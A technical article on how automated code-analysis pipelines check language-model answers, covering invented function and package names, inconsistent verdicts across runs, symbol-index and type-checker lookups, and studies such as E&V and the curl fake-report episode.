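# Checking language-model outputs in automated code-analysis pipelines

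## What code-analysis pipelines ask of language models, and how the answers fail

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text piece by piece, following statistical patterns in the text it was trained on. Much of that text is source code, and programmers use LLMs both to write software and to answer questions about existing software. In the simplest arrangement, a person asks the question and reads the answer. A code-analysis pipeline replaces that person with a chain of programs, each using the output of the one before. One program collects code and sends it to the model, and another acts on the model's answer, perhaps by closing a bug report, fetching another function or installing a package.

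If a language model's answer is wrong, the next program in the pipeline works from the wrong answer. Developers therefore put checks between the model and that program. Which check helps depends on the task and the kind of error.

### Three pipelines

Static analysis tools scan large code bases for possible bugs without running the code, and most of what they report is harmless. At the Chinese company Tencent, an in-house analyser scans every code change programmers submit. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 of its alarms, which Tencent's reviewers had classified as 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs. A reviewer needs about ten minutes per alarm, and a second reviewer repeats the work for every alarm the first dismisses. In the experiments, a model received the alarm and the code around the suspect line, which in some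 set-ups ran to hundreds of lines. It returned a verdict of real bug or false alarm, with an explanation. A script can use the verdict alone to drop the alarms marked false and pass on the rest.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from IBM Research that automates more of the chain. The system derives search rules from past security fixes and lists every function call in a project that matches a rule. The model receives the rule and a few matching calls from one file, and returns a verdict with evidence that covers the dangerous operation, the route by which data reaches it, and any safeguards on the way. Another LLM-based program takes the calls marked as buggy, builds the software and tries to trigger the bug. A mistaken "buggy" wastes one such attempt, but a mistaken "safe" goes uncorrected because no later step checks the call again.

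Many such systems also include static-analysis results in the prompt as evidence for the model. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), evaluations of these designs measure the whole pipeline's performance and do not isolate how the model treats incorrect evidence.

Crash tracing looks for the cause of a failure that has already happened. *KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces crashes in the Linux kernel. Its language models receive the crash report, the log messages and the system calls (requests to the kernel) that triggered the crash. They return a graph of causes and effects in which every node has a file path, a function name and a range of lines. A program checks the graph's format, and further LLM-based steps use the graph to rank suspect files and then suspect functions. On 279 real crashes, the system ranked the faulty function first in 33% of cases. For the 115 crashes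 whose reports and logs never mention the faulty function, it did so in only 5%. A graph can therefore pass the format check and still lead to the wrong function. An earlier crash tracer, *E&V* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), required only a category, a variable, a line and a caller as output.

In the remaining pipeline, the model receives a request in ordinary language and returns a program that calls one or more libraries, often with a command to install them. The output goes first to a package manager, which downloads whatever package has the given name, and then to a compiler or interpreter.

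In alert sorting and crash tracing, the model answers questions about existing code, and that code determines whether each answer is true. Newly written code has no such original. The functions a generated program defines exist once it is written, and only the names it uses from outside must exist already. New code is also easier to test in one respect, since a machine can compile and run it as it stands, whereas somebody must turn a statement about old code into something that runs before a machine can test it.

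### Terms for code, sampling and error rates

Most of the checks begin with parsing. A parser uses the programming language's grammar to turn source code into a syntax tree, in which functions contain statements and statements contain expressions. A tool can use these trees to build a symbol index, a table of every name defined in the code base with its kind, location and scope. It can also build a call graph, which records which functions call which others. Data flow is the movement of a value through the program, from where it enters, through assignments and calls, to the operation that uses it.

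Parsing the same file twice gives the same tree. LLMs offer no such guarantee, because they normally produce text by sampling. At each step the model computes a score z for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, a high T spreads it out, and at a setting of 0 the software takes the top token. Because the software otherwise samples from these probabilities, the same prompt can produce structurally different programs on separate calls, as *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) describes for code generation. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make their results reproducible, but this does not make the answers more likely to be correct. Another common remedy is a majority vote,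 in which the pipeline sends the model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer.

Three ratios describe how well a model sorts alarms, if "keep" means that it calls an alarm a real bug:

- precision = real bugs kept / all alarms kept
- recall = real bugs kept / all real bugs
- specificity = false alarms dismissed / all false alarms

The Tencent data show why accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is not enough to judge a method. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 kept about 87 of the 105 real bugs (a recall of 0.83) but also about 243 of the 328 false alarms (a specificity of 0.26), so its precision was 0.26 and its accuracy 0.40. The four models that Du and colleagues tested this way had accuracies between 0.40 and 0.55, even with a majority vote over three runs. LineVul, an older classifier, had a higher accuracy, 0.76, because it dismissed every alarm,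 which gave it a specificity of 1 and a recall of 0. The best method in the study gave the models conditions that static analysis had extracted from the code. It dismissed 94–98% of the false alarms, but its recall ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, so it also dismissed between an eighth and a quarter of the real bugs.

### Invented names, self-contradiction and false claims

An invented name is a function, variable, parameter or package that does not exist where the model's output places it. For library code, *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts missing libraries, functions and parameters as hallucinations, meaning plausible but unfounded output. It excludes syntax errors, which it compares to grammar mistakes. Newer models still invent names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages mentioned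 by five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 did not exist.

A model's answers can contradict each other in two ways. The model may answer the same question differently on another occasion, or its answers to two different questions may not both be true. For example, one answer may be that a function never returns a negative number, and another that the caller must handle the −1 that the function returns.

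Recent work provides ample evidence of the first form. Wu and colleagues scanned one version of Pillow, a Python library for images, ten times with the same model (GPT-5 mini) and the same 8,115 candidate calls. Each run reported a similar number of bugs, between 125 and 147, but the locations varied. Together the ten runs reported bugs in 243 different places, only 56 of which appeared in every run. The disagreement came from the 6.3% of candidates that switched between "buggy" and "false positive" at least once.

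Results from larger models also vary between runs. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 prompts through a vulnerability-checking pipeline ten times each, using four Claude models up to Opus 4.8. On average, the most common verdict for a prompt accounted for 81% of its runs, and about eight of the 26 prompts got the same verdict all ten times. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three identical runs, though Gemini came close.

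*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells a static analyser, suggests that models' findings vary more between scans when the analyser doesn't report the same bug. Findings that Snyk's own analyser also reports appeared in all five scans 85% of the time, compared with 14% for the models' additional findings. Some of the unstable findings may still be real, because a vendor's tool is not a complete list of bugs. When answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

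A false claim about real names is an untrue statement about functions and lines that do exist. This failure does the most damage in alert sorting, where a confident "this cannot happen" causes a real bug to be discarded. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested filters on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. Filters that left the decision to GPT-5.5 discarded between 11 and 18 of the 40. The one that discarded 11 was a coding agent explicitly instructed to put avoiding this error first. In a separate trial, GPT-5.5 also saw the output of a rigorous analyser and still dismissed four confirmed bugs, three of them because it reasoned incorrectly about how C treats integers. At Tencent, models often overlooked boundary conditions in code with many loops and nested branches. The alarms that every method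 got wrong were in code with an average of 21 more conditional statements than the rest.

Published taxonomies of code hallucination use other categories. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) lists five taxonomies, some organized by what the code conflicts with and others by the error it causes when it runs. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 studies and merged earlier schemes. They separate errors of factuality (a call to a library function that does not exist), faithfulness (bubble sort where the user asked for merge sort) and compatibility (a feature that the installed version of a library lacks). In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found twelve types of hallucination in 3,120 samples of generated code, but they count only direct conflicts with the request, the surrounding code or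 general knowledge. They classify a program that follows the request but fails because of a slip in logic as an error, not a hallucination.

That boundary is sensible for studying why models go wrong, but it suits a pipeline less well, because a logic error does the same harm as an invented function and is harder to spot. Both schemes also classify one output at a time, so they have no category for disagreement between two runs. The division into invented names, self-contradiction and false claims about real names is based on what a checking program would have to examine in each case: an index of names, a second answer, or the behaviour of the code.

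### An example program and four answers

A short C program illustrates the differences. The function `handle` receives a message's header, which the sender controls, and its body. `parse_len` converts the header to a whole number, and `copy_body` copies that many bytes of the body into `buf`, which holds 64 bytes.

```c
1  int parse_len(const char *s) { return atoi(s); }
2  void copy_body(char *dst, const char *src, int n) {
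3      if (n > 64) return;
4      memcpy(dst, src, n);
5  }
6  void handle(const char *hdr, const char *body) {
7      char buf[64];
8      int n = parse_len(hdr);
9      copy_body(buf, body, n);
10 }
```

Suppose that a pipeline asks whether this code has a memory error, and that the model returns one of these answers:

- **A:** `parse_length()`, called at line 8, returns an unchecked value.
- **B:** The program passes `n` on at line 9 and then reads it from the header at line 8.
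- **C:** A header of 100 makes line 4 write past the end of `buf`.
- **D:** A header of −1 makes line 4 write past the end of `buf`.

Answer A contains an invented name, `parse_length`; the function at line 8 is `parse_len`. A human reader would correct the name without thinking and might find the remark useful, since nothing checks the value before line 9 passes it on. But a program that looks up `parse_length` to fetch its source finds nothing.

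Answer B uses only real names and real lines, but the order it gives is impossible. `handle` contains no loop, so line 8 always runs before line 9. Answer C is false because 100 is greater than 64, so the check on line 3 makes `copy_body` return before it copies anything.

Answer D is true. Because −1 is not greater than 64, it passes the check on line 3. The third parameter of `memcpy` has an unsigned type, which cannot hold negative numbers, so C converts −1 to the largest value of that type, 2^64 − 1 on a typical 64-bit machine. The copy then runs far past the 64 bytes of `buf`.

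People also miss mistakes of this sort. Li and colleagues describe an Android audio driver that takes a 64-bit integer from the user, rejects it if it exceeds 16, then stores it as a 32-bit integer and uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. The value −(2^32 − 17) is negative, so it passes the test, but it becomes 17 on conversion and the loop writes one element past the end of the array. An earlier LLM-based filter and a manual review had both missed the bug.

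| Answer | Names and lines exist | Order is possible | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | – | no |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | yes | yes |

No single check sorts all four. A lookup in a symbol index rejects only A. A parser-based test of order rejects B but cannot separate C from D, because both rely on the same real data flow, from the header to `n` at line 8, through the call at line 9, to `memcpy` at line 4. They differ only in the header's value. Running the program with each header separates them, since 100 makes the function return early and −1 makes it overrun the buffer. But this check doesn't work for A and B, which give no input to try, and somebody first has to write a harness, a small program that calls `handle` with a chosen header.

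Repeating the question is of limited help because a model that overlooks line 3 may give answer C every time. If the pipeline records only whether line 4 can overflow `buf`, C and D both count as votes for "yes", which happens to be correct. A linked question, such as what `copy_body` does when `n` is 100, can expose C if the model answers it correctly.

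## Checking that functions, variables and line numbers exist in the analysed code

Answer A is the easiest of the four to catch. The pipeline already has the source code, so a program can look up the invented `parse_length` and find that nothing defines it. This existence check doesn't require querying the model again or running the code under test. However, a program must be able to find the names and line numbers in the model's answer, which it can't do reliably if the answer is free prose.

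### Putting the answer into fixed fields

*E&V*, a 2023 crash tracer by Hao and colleagues, had GPT-4 report its results in fixed fields. Starting from the variable behind a Linux kernel crash, the model had to trace the bad value back to the function that produced it. The researchers wrote the procedure as pseudo-code, an informal program meant for reading, and told the model to carry it out step by step on source code that another program supplied. If the value had come in as a parameter, the model printed four fields: a category ("parameter of function"), the variable the caller had passed, the line of the call, and the calling function's name. A second model call converted this output to JSON, a standard text format for labelled fields.

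A program then rejected any output that had a missing field or a category not on a fixed list. These checks catch errors, and the trace also depends on them because the category determines which step runs next and the fields are that step's input.

Newer tools collect similar fields. *Antaeus* (2026), a system that looks for logic flaws in whole repositories, reports each suspect function with its name, file, line range and an identifier. In *Antares* (2026), models that search for vulnerable files submit a ranked list of paths, and a JSON schema (a description of the permitted fields and their types) requires each entry to be a text string. The schema doesn't require the files to exist, so a well-formed submission can still contain an invented path. *Antares* also lets the model report separately that it found no vulnerability. Without that option, a model that found nothing would still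 have to list something.

*Increasing precision of static code analysis using large language models* (Panov, Shimchik et al., 2025) compares four ways of getting an answer that a program can classify. The simplest, used in the paper's own filter for sorting warnings about C# code, is a prompt that requires a "Yes" or "No" in a fixed place, though the model occasionally ignores this. A second method lets the model answer freely, then sends another request to reduce the answer to one word, which takes longer. A JSON schema guarantees the right fields but prevents a model from reasoning before it answers, unless the software applies the schema only to the text after the reasoning. A formal grammar can restrict the output as tightly as the developer likes, but the answers may get worse if it forces the model far from what it would otherwise write.

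With the simple instruction, each of the five models that Panov and colleagues compared gave no usable answer for between 3 and 31 of 1,140 warnings, and the smallest model had the most failures. A pipeline needs a rule for even a few such cases, because counting a missing answer as "false alarm" will sometimes discard a real bug.

### Four ways to look up a name

The simplest lookup is a text search, which *WorldBench* (2026) uses to check quotations. In this benchmark, language models write programs that draw three-dimensional landscapes, and another model must quote the source lines that create each item. A quote counts if at least 80% of its lines occur in the source, ignoring spaces. A line with a garbled ending still matches if its first 85% is exact. Small copying errors do no harm in quotations, but this tolerance would be risky for single names, because function names often differ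 only in their last few letters.

Text search also returns false matches. Searching the example program for `n` finds the letter inside `int` and `return`. Restricting the search to whole words leaves the matches on lines 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9, but in a larger program it would still match an `n` in a comment or an error message.

A syntax tree removes those matches, since the parser has already separated comments and strings from code. The tree also distinguishes a definition from a call, and a function from a variable. Tools such as tree-sitter, a parser that supports many programming languages, can produce the tree without building the project. Panov and colleagues point out that these general parsers can be inaccurate because their grammars contain mistakes or lag behind new language versions, and because they don't read included header files.

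Scope-aware resolution also connects each use of a name to its declaration. In the example program, `n` is the parameter of `copy_body` on lines 2 to 4 and a separate variable in `handle` on lines 8 and 9. A lookup in the syntax tree can confirm that the program has an `n`, but only resolution establishes which one a given line uses. The C# tool of Panov and colleagues can resolve names with the compiler's symbol table, or with a code-navigation database that also records every use of a name and the inheritance between classes.

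The most reliable lookup uses an index built while compiling the project, because the compiler expands macros (text substitutions made before compilation) and reads the header files and any files that the build creates. This requires the project to build, which is often difficult with old or unfamiliar code. The index also covers only the compiled configuration, so an index of the Linux version will not include a function that exists only in the Windows version.

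*E&V* combined these methods to save time. It used an index built with the Clang compiler to find the right file, then fetched only that file from the version that had crashed. The file could not compile without its header files, so *E&V* extracted the function with a basic syntax tree and text patterns.

### Testing the fields against each other

A variable and a line can both exist but be unrelated, so Hao and colleagues also checked them together. Their program checked whether the variable occurred in the cited line, whether that line was in the source code given to the model, whether the line contained a function call, and whether the calling function appeared in the crash's call trace, the list of functions that were active when the kernel failed.

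Suppose a pipeline applies similar rules to the example program and requires a variable, a line and the function called on that line. The four answers then look like this:

| Answer | Variable | Line | Function called there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `n` | 8 | `parse_length` | rejected |
| B | `n` | 9, then 8 | `copy_body`, then `parse_len` | accepted |
| C | `n` | 4 | `memcpy` | accepted |
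| D | `n` | 4 | `memcpy` | accepted |

A fails twice, because `parse_length` has no definition and because the call on line 8 is to a different function. B refers to two real calls, and none of the rules concerns which line runs first. C and D have identical fields, because the header's value is neither a name nor a line number. (`memcpy` comes from the C standard library, so this code contains only the call; library names need a lookup of their own.)

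*WorldBench* contains a real case like C. One model quoted line 451 of a program as the code that created a mist. The line existed exactly as quoted, but no picture of the running program showed any mist.

A rule that the named variable must appear on the cited line can also reject D, the one true answer. D concerns a write past the end of `buf`, so a model might reasonably put `buf` in the variable field. But the array is named `dst` inside `copy_body`, so `buf` does not appear on line 4, the cited line. Either the prompt has to require the name used on the cited line, or the checking program has to trace the argument on line 9 to the parameter on line 2.

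Checks on line numbers need more tolerance than checks on names. *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) reports that models often gave the wrong line number, even when the prompt printed a number in front of every line. Its method has the model return the code with a marker after each faulty line. A separate program then looks for the text of each marked line in the original, starting at the same position and searching up and down. The model may shorten unimportant passages to "...", so a line's position can differ between the two versions, and a line that occurs twice may be matched to the wrong copy.

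When a quotation fails the check in *WorldBench*, a model picks line numbers from a numbered extract of the file, and a program copies out those lines. The model can still pick the wrong lines, but it can't invent any. The validation instructions in *PROBE* (2026), a study of bug reports by coding agents, treat a slightly wrong line number as a detail to correct. The rejection reason "code-mismatch" is only for reports in which the bug itself is wrong, for example because the quoted code isn't in the file.

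Checking only that a line number lies within the file is a weak test, because a wrong number in a long file will usually still land on some line. *E&V* avoided relying on this test by comparing the text of the line. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026) did something similar for its own notes on research software, looking up 3,547 references to files and lines in the exact versions cited. Of these, 3,306 led to a line of code, 132 had no line number, 102 gave a path that did not exist in that version, and only 7 pointed past the end of a file. Because a wrong number could still lead to a line of code, the study also recorded the text of each cited line. It separately assessed whether facts taken from the software or its paper supported the study's claims.

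Arafat (2025), in *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension*, checks ranges of lines. The system first retrieves pieces of code that seem relevant to a question, and it accepts a citation only if the range overlaps one of those pieces. A cited range from line a to line b overlaps a piece from c to d if

a ≤ d and c ≤ b

In Arafat's examples, the test catches a citation of a file that does not exist, `auth/validator.py`, and a citation of lines 800–850 in a file that ends at line 664. Arafat reports no hallucinated citations across six small models and 180 questions about Python projects. This is largely because the rule blocks any citation that fails the test, and the result doesn't measure whether the explanations were true. A citation of an entire file would also pass. In Arafat's third example, a model cited the code for routing web requests but not the file defining the exceptions that this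 code raises. Arafat counts this among the failures that the check prevents, but an overlap test can't detect a missing citation.

### What the check achieved on Linux crashes in 2023

*E&V* is still useful as an early measurement because Hao and colleagues ran the same system with and without its checks. They used 170 crashes found by syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel. All were memory errors that developers had already fixed, and their patches showed where the faults had been.

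The model first answered at temperature 0. If an answer failed a check, the system built a new prompt, raised the temperature by 0.2 and tried again, up to ten times. The system correctly blamed a function in 48 cases (28%) without the checks and in 138 (81%) with them.

For the 90 additional cases, the model carried out 546 analyses, each of a single trace step, and 139 of them failed a check. In 22 failures the category was not on the list, and in 32 a field was missing. The other 85 were inconsistent, with fields that did not match each other or the source code. No crash in this group had more than four failures, so the temperature can't have risen above 0.8 for any crash.

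Verification used 46% of the system's tokens. Hao and colleagues call this a 46% increase, but it is an increase of about 85% over the tokens used for everything else.

The 81% depends on a generous definition of "correct". In 64 cases the patch changed the blamed function, and in 29 it changed a function that the blamed one calls directly. In the other 45, the patched function was only related to the blamed one, for example because it was in the same file or module. Hao and colleagues count these as correct because the same developers would probably fix both functions. That is reasonable if the goal is to send a crash to the right team, but much less reasonable if the next program in the pipeline will try to repair the blamed function.

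Leaving out the 45 related cases reduces the result to 93 of 170, or 55%. Even if all 48 successes without verification met this stricter standard, verification would still produce 45 more. If only the patched function counts, the minimum gain falls to 16.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the checks and how much from retrying. The next step cannot use an answer with an unknown category or a missing field, so a system that never retries could hardly recover from one. These two kinds made up 54 of the 139 failures, and almost any second attempt might have helped. A fairer comparison would have been with a system that retried just as often but at random, or one that retried only when the program could not read the answer, but Hao and colleagues tested neither.

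A small calculation shows what the retry loop can do at best. Suppose that each attempt gives a correct answer with probability p, and a wrong answer that passes the checks with probability q. All other answers fail. If the attempts are independent and the loop continues until something passes, the accepted answer is correct with probability

p / (p + q)

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, a single attempt is right 30% of the time and the loop is right 60% of the time. More retries will not raise the loop's figure, because it stops at the first answer that passes, right or wrong. Raising it requires a check that lowers q. In practice, the attempts are not independent, because a model may repeat the same mistake.

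Hao and colleagues also argue that a failed check means the result must be wrong. This is a little too strong, because a model can name the right function but give the wrong line number. They examined by hand the 32 crashes that the full system got wrong and found the tracing itself accurate. They attributed the errors to patches elsewhere in the code and to source code that the retrieval program did not find.

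GPT-4 is several generations old, so there is little reason to expect the same gain from a current model. A modern schema would also prevent most of the 54 format failures. The lookup against the source remains more relevant, since *WorldBench* and *PROBE* both check whether quoted code is in the file.

### Real names that a lookup misses

Macros were one reason why *E&V* failed to find source code. In C, a macro can assemble a function's name from parts:

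```c
#define GETTER(f) int get_##f(void) { return f; }
GETTER(size)
```

A macro such as `GETTER` can define a function called `get_size` without the text `get_size` appearing in the source lines that define it. A text search then finds no definition, and a parser that doesn't expand macros finds only what looks like a call to `GETTER`. If a model correctly mentions `get_size`, both lookups will wrongly flag the name as invented. An index built from the real compilation contains the function.

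Generated code causes the same problem on a larger scale. Many projects create source files during the build, for example from a description of a message format, and don't store them in the repository. Panov and colleagues give macros, header files and generated files as reasons to take the syntax tree from the compiler or analyser itself.

Compilation does not help with names that are created only when the program runs. A Python program can join the text `handle_` to the type of an incoming message and call the function with the resulting name. It can also attach new functions to an object while running. In code like this, a failed lookup is weak evidence that the model invented the name, so it is better to record the name as unresolved.

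Overloading, where several functions share a name but take different parameters, can cause the checking program to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. If the index keeps only one entry per name, the program may compare a correct answer with the wrong function and reject its line number. If the program ignores parameters, it will accept a claim about a version of the function that doesn't exist. Inheritance causes a similar problem, because a method's code may be in a parent class, and a search limited to the class named in the model's answer will miss it.

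The last common cause is mismatched versions. If the model reads today's code but the index is a week old, every function added since then looks invented. Line numbers go out of date even faster, since one new line at the top of a file shifts all the others. Using one fixed version of the code, as *E&V* did with the version that had crashed, prevents this for a single analysis. Findings kept for longer need another rule. *Assay* (2026), a system for reviewing AI-assisted changes to software, treats a claim as stale once the code it concerns has changed, and its program rejects stale claims.

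### Rejecting, replacing or asking again

When a lookup fails, the pipeline can drop the model's answer. GPTScan, an analyser for smart contracts, does this with findings whose variables do not exist. Dropping an answer is safe only if the pipeline doesn't also drop the question the model was answering. When a model sorts alerts, for example, an invented name in its explanation is a reason to discard its verdict but not the alert, which may point to a real bug.

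Another option is to send the case to a person. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a production system for sorting Android crashes that does this before the model answers. A program takes the app's topmost function from the crash's call trace and looks it up in an index of the repository. If it finds no match, the case goes to manual review. Before this rule, a freely operating agent would invent a plausible cause from the trace alone. Mistaken tickets fell from about 30% to 8%. The paper attributes the drop to this rule and one other design decision, and the rule's separate contribution is unknown.

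Replacing the invented name with the nearest real one often works. Programs usually measure nearness by edit distance, the fewest characters one must add, delete or change to turn one name into another. The distance from `parse_length` to `parse_len` is three. With that substitution, answer A becomes "`parse_len()`, called at line 8, returns an unchecked value", which is true and useful.

Suppose the model had instead answered, "`parse_ulen()` rejects negative headers, so the call at line 9 is safe." The program has no `parse_ulen`, so a lookup stops the answer. The nearest real name, one letter away, is again `parse_len`. If the pipeline substitutes that name, the answer passes the lookup because every name and line in it exists, but the claim is false. `parse_len` returns −1 for a header of −1, which causes the overflow in answer D. The repair has hidden an error that the lookup had caught,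 and a pipeline that accepts the repaired answer will dismiss a real bug.

The two cases have the same structure, and edit distance can't distinguish them. In the first, the model gave the wrong name for a function in its input, while in the second it invented a function and gave a description that doesn't fit any real one. A stricter limit on edit distance would not help, because the harmful substitution is the smaller one.

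Asking the model again may not correct a claim about a function that doesn't exist. If the new prompt only reports that `parse_ulen` doesn't exist, the model may substitute `parse_len` and leave the rest of the claim unchanged. Supplying the source of the real function and requesting a new analysis is safer, because the model then has to base its claim on the code. If a pipeline gives the model a list of real names to choose from, the list should include "none of these".

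### Bug reports about functions that do not exist

Before automated lookups became common, maintainers of open-source software often made these checks by hand. In the best-known case, the developers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, received a report in May 2025 of a security hole in the way curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol for loading web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts that the report looked credible and included sample attack code and debugger output. But the main function it described did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said he had wasted far too much time on it.

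*HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) refers to an invented function, `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. The name is plausible because ngtcp2 is a real networking library that curl can use. Searching only curl's own source would therefore not have established whether the function existed, so an index would also have had to cover ngtcp2.

Stenberg's post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimates that about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025 were low-quality AI-written reports, and that only about 5% of all submissions described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. According to heise online's *cURL maintainer*, the invented function led Stenberg to require reporters to state whether they had used AI, and to ban those who sent in AI-generated rubbish.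 Brockmeier reports that people soon stopped admitting to using AI, and that curl ended its cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026.

Invented reports have almost disappeared at curl since spring 2026. The project now receives more than one report a day, nearly all involving AI, and most describe code that exists. Developers spend their time deciding whether the behaviour is a vulnerability and how serious it is, and looking up names can't answer either question.

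## Checking library calls and package names against what is published

An index of a program's own code can't show whether a library function such as `memcpy` exists. Generated code depends heavily on libraries, and a short data-analysis script may consist almost entirely of library calls. To check these calls, the checker needs a list of what each library offers. If the code also requires new packages, the checker must decide whether each one is safe to install, which takes more than confirming that it exists.

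### Where the list of names comes from

A checker can take its list of valid names from the installed library, type stubs or documentation. In Python, a program can import a library, list everything in it, and often read each function's parameters. The result matches the installed version exactly. However, importing a library runs some of its code, so this method is unsafe for a package that nobody has examined.

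Type stubs are files that list the names, parameters and types of a library's functions without the code that implements them. Type checkers, which look for operations used on the wrong type of data, can read stubs instead of running the library. A stub may be less specific than the library, for instance if it leaves a parameter's type undefined. Documentation can also be incomplete, but the functions it omits are usually internal ones, which generated code shouldn't call anyway.

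Each of the three sources describes a particular version of a library. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* lists `tf.Session` and `sklearn.externals` among its examples of invented features, but both existed in older releases of TensorFlow and scikit-learn. A model that writes them has probably learned from old code. A checker with an equally old list of names would accept them, and the program would then crash on a newer release.

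Before it can look anything up, the checker has to work out which library a call refers to:

```python
1  import pandas as pd
2  df = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
3  df.averge("price")
```

The parser records `pd` as an alias for `pandas` when it reads line 1. The checker can then expand the call on line 2 to `pandas.read_csv` and find it in the list. Line 3 is harder to check because `df` is a value, not a library. To reject the invented method `averge`, the checker needs type information showing that `read_csv` returns a `DataFrame` (the pandas type for tables) and that this type has no such method.

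### Misspelled calls in 200 snippets

Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, built a checker that imports each library, lists its functions and resolves aliases as above. It looks for functions that don't exist in the library (`pd.read_exel`), calls without their library prefix (`read_csv` on its own), and calls that don't match their arguments, such as `pd.read_excel` with a file ending in `.csv`. It then edits the code, replacing an unknown name with the nearest real one by edit distance or adding a missing import.

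The test set was 200 Python snippets that GPT-5 had written for five common libraries. Of these, 161 contained one of the targeted mistakes and 39 were clean. The checker caught 141 of the 161 and corrected 124. It flagged none of the clean snippets. The run took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

In 48 of the 161 mistakes, the function existed and only the import or prefix was missing. The checker caught 47 of these, along with 93 of the 110 misspelled calls and one of the three calls that contradicted their arguments. It missed `plt.plotx`, a misspelling of Matplotlib's `plt.plot`. A lookup should catch this easily, and Khati and colleagues don't explain why theirs didn't.

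No false alarms in 39 snippets is a good result, but the sample is small. If the true false-alarm rate is f and the snippets are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm among 39 is (1 − f)^39. The largest f that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 0.074

At 95% confidence, the checker could still flag about 7% of sound code. This matters because most code in practice is sound, whereas four-fifths of the test snippets contained a mistake. Suppose only 10% of snippets are wrong, and the checker catches 87.6% of them, as in the test, but also flags 7.4% of the rest. Only 57% of its warnings would then be correct, compared with 100% in the test.

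The checker corrected errors less reliably than it detected them, and it flagged 17 snippets that it did not properly repair. In one of them, the model had written `np.arrya` where the task called for an average. The checker substituted `np.array` because it is the nearest name in the NumPy library, but that function stores numbers without averaging them. The right function was `np.mean`. The original line would have stopped the program with an error, whereas the corrected line could run and pass on the wrong result. The substitution of `parse_len` for `parse_ulen` in the example program hides an error in the same way.

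### Type checkers on benchmark programs

Khati and colleagues argue, without reporting a test, that ordinary type checkers such as Mypy often fail to detect calls to nonexistent functions such as `pd.read_exel`. In *An Empirical Analysis*, Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested Mypy and Pyright, a type checker that does more than Mypy to infer types the programmer hasn't written down. They supplied both with automatically generated stubs. They also used the libraries' documentation to build a grammar that accepts only calls to the functions listed there. Finally, they asked a language model, o3-mini, whether each program would run.

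Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models wrote the programs. The tasks came from three benchmarks that require libraries and include tests. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems for seven libraries, Odex has 945 problems for 79 libraries, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems for 139. Miranda-Pena and colleagues counted a program as containing an invented feature if it failed with a Python error for a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute or a wrong type. The table shows what share of these programs each method flagged, from the model with the lowest share to the one with the highest.

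| Method | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Khati and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong. A type checker that has stubs for pandas will report `pd.read_exel` as an error. Without stubs, Mypy can be set to treat everything from the library as having an unknown type. It then accepts any name, so the claim is fair in that case. Even with stubs, Mypy missed at least nine in ten of the invented features on BigCodeBench, possibly because it skips the body of any function without type annotations by default.

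Pyright's range of 14–85% is also the study's headline result, but it includes any warning about a faulty program, even one about something harmless. Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 200 failures from each benchmark by hand to judge how often the warnings were right and whether a static tool could in principle have found the fault. The next table counts a program as flagged if either Mypy or Pyright reported it.

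| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

On Odex, only about one in five flagged programs had a warning that identified the real fault. This makes little difference to a pipeline that discards every flagged program, since those programs were faulty anyway. But if the pipeline sends the warning to a model for repair, the model will usually be working on the wrong problem.

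The type checkers also flag many programs that work. On BigCodeBench, only 34% of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged contained any error. The study reports a precision of 1 for invented features in almost every case, but this figure can't include warnings about working programs.

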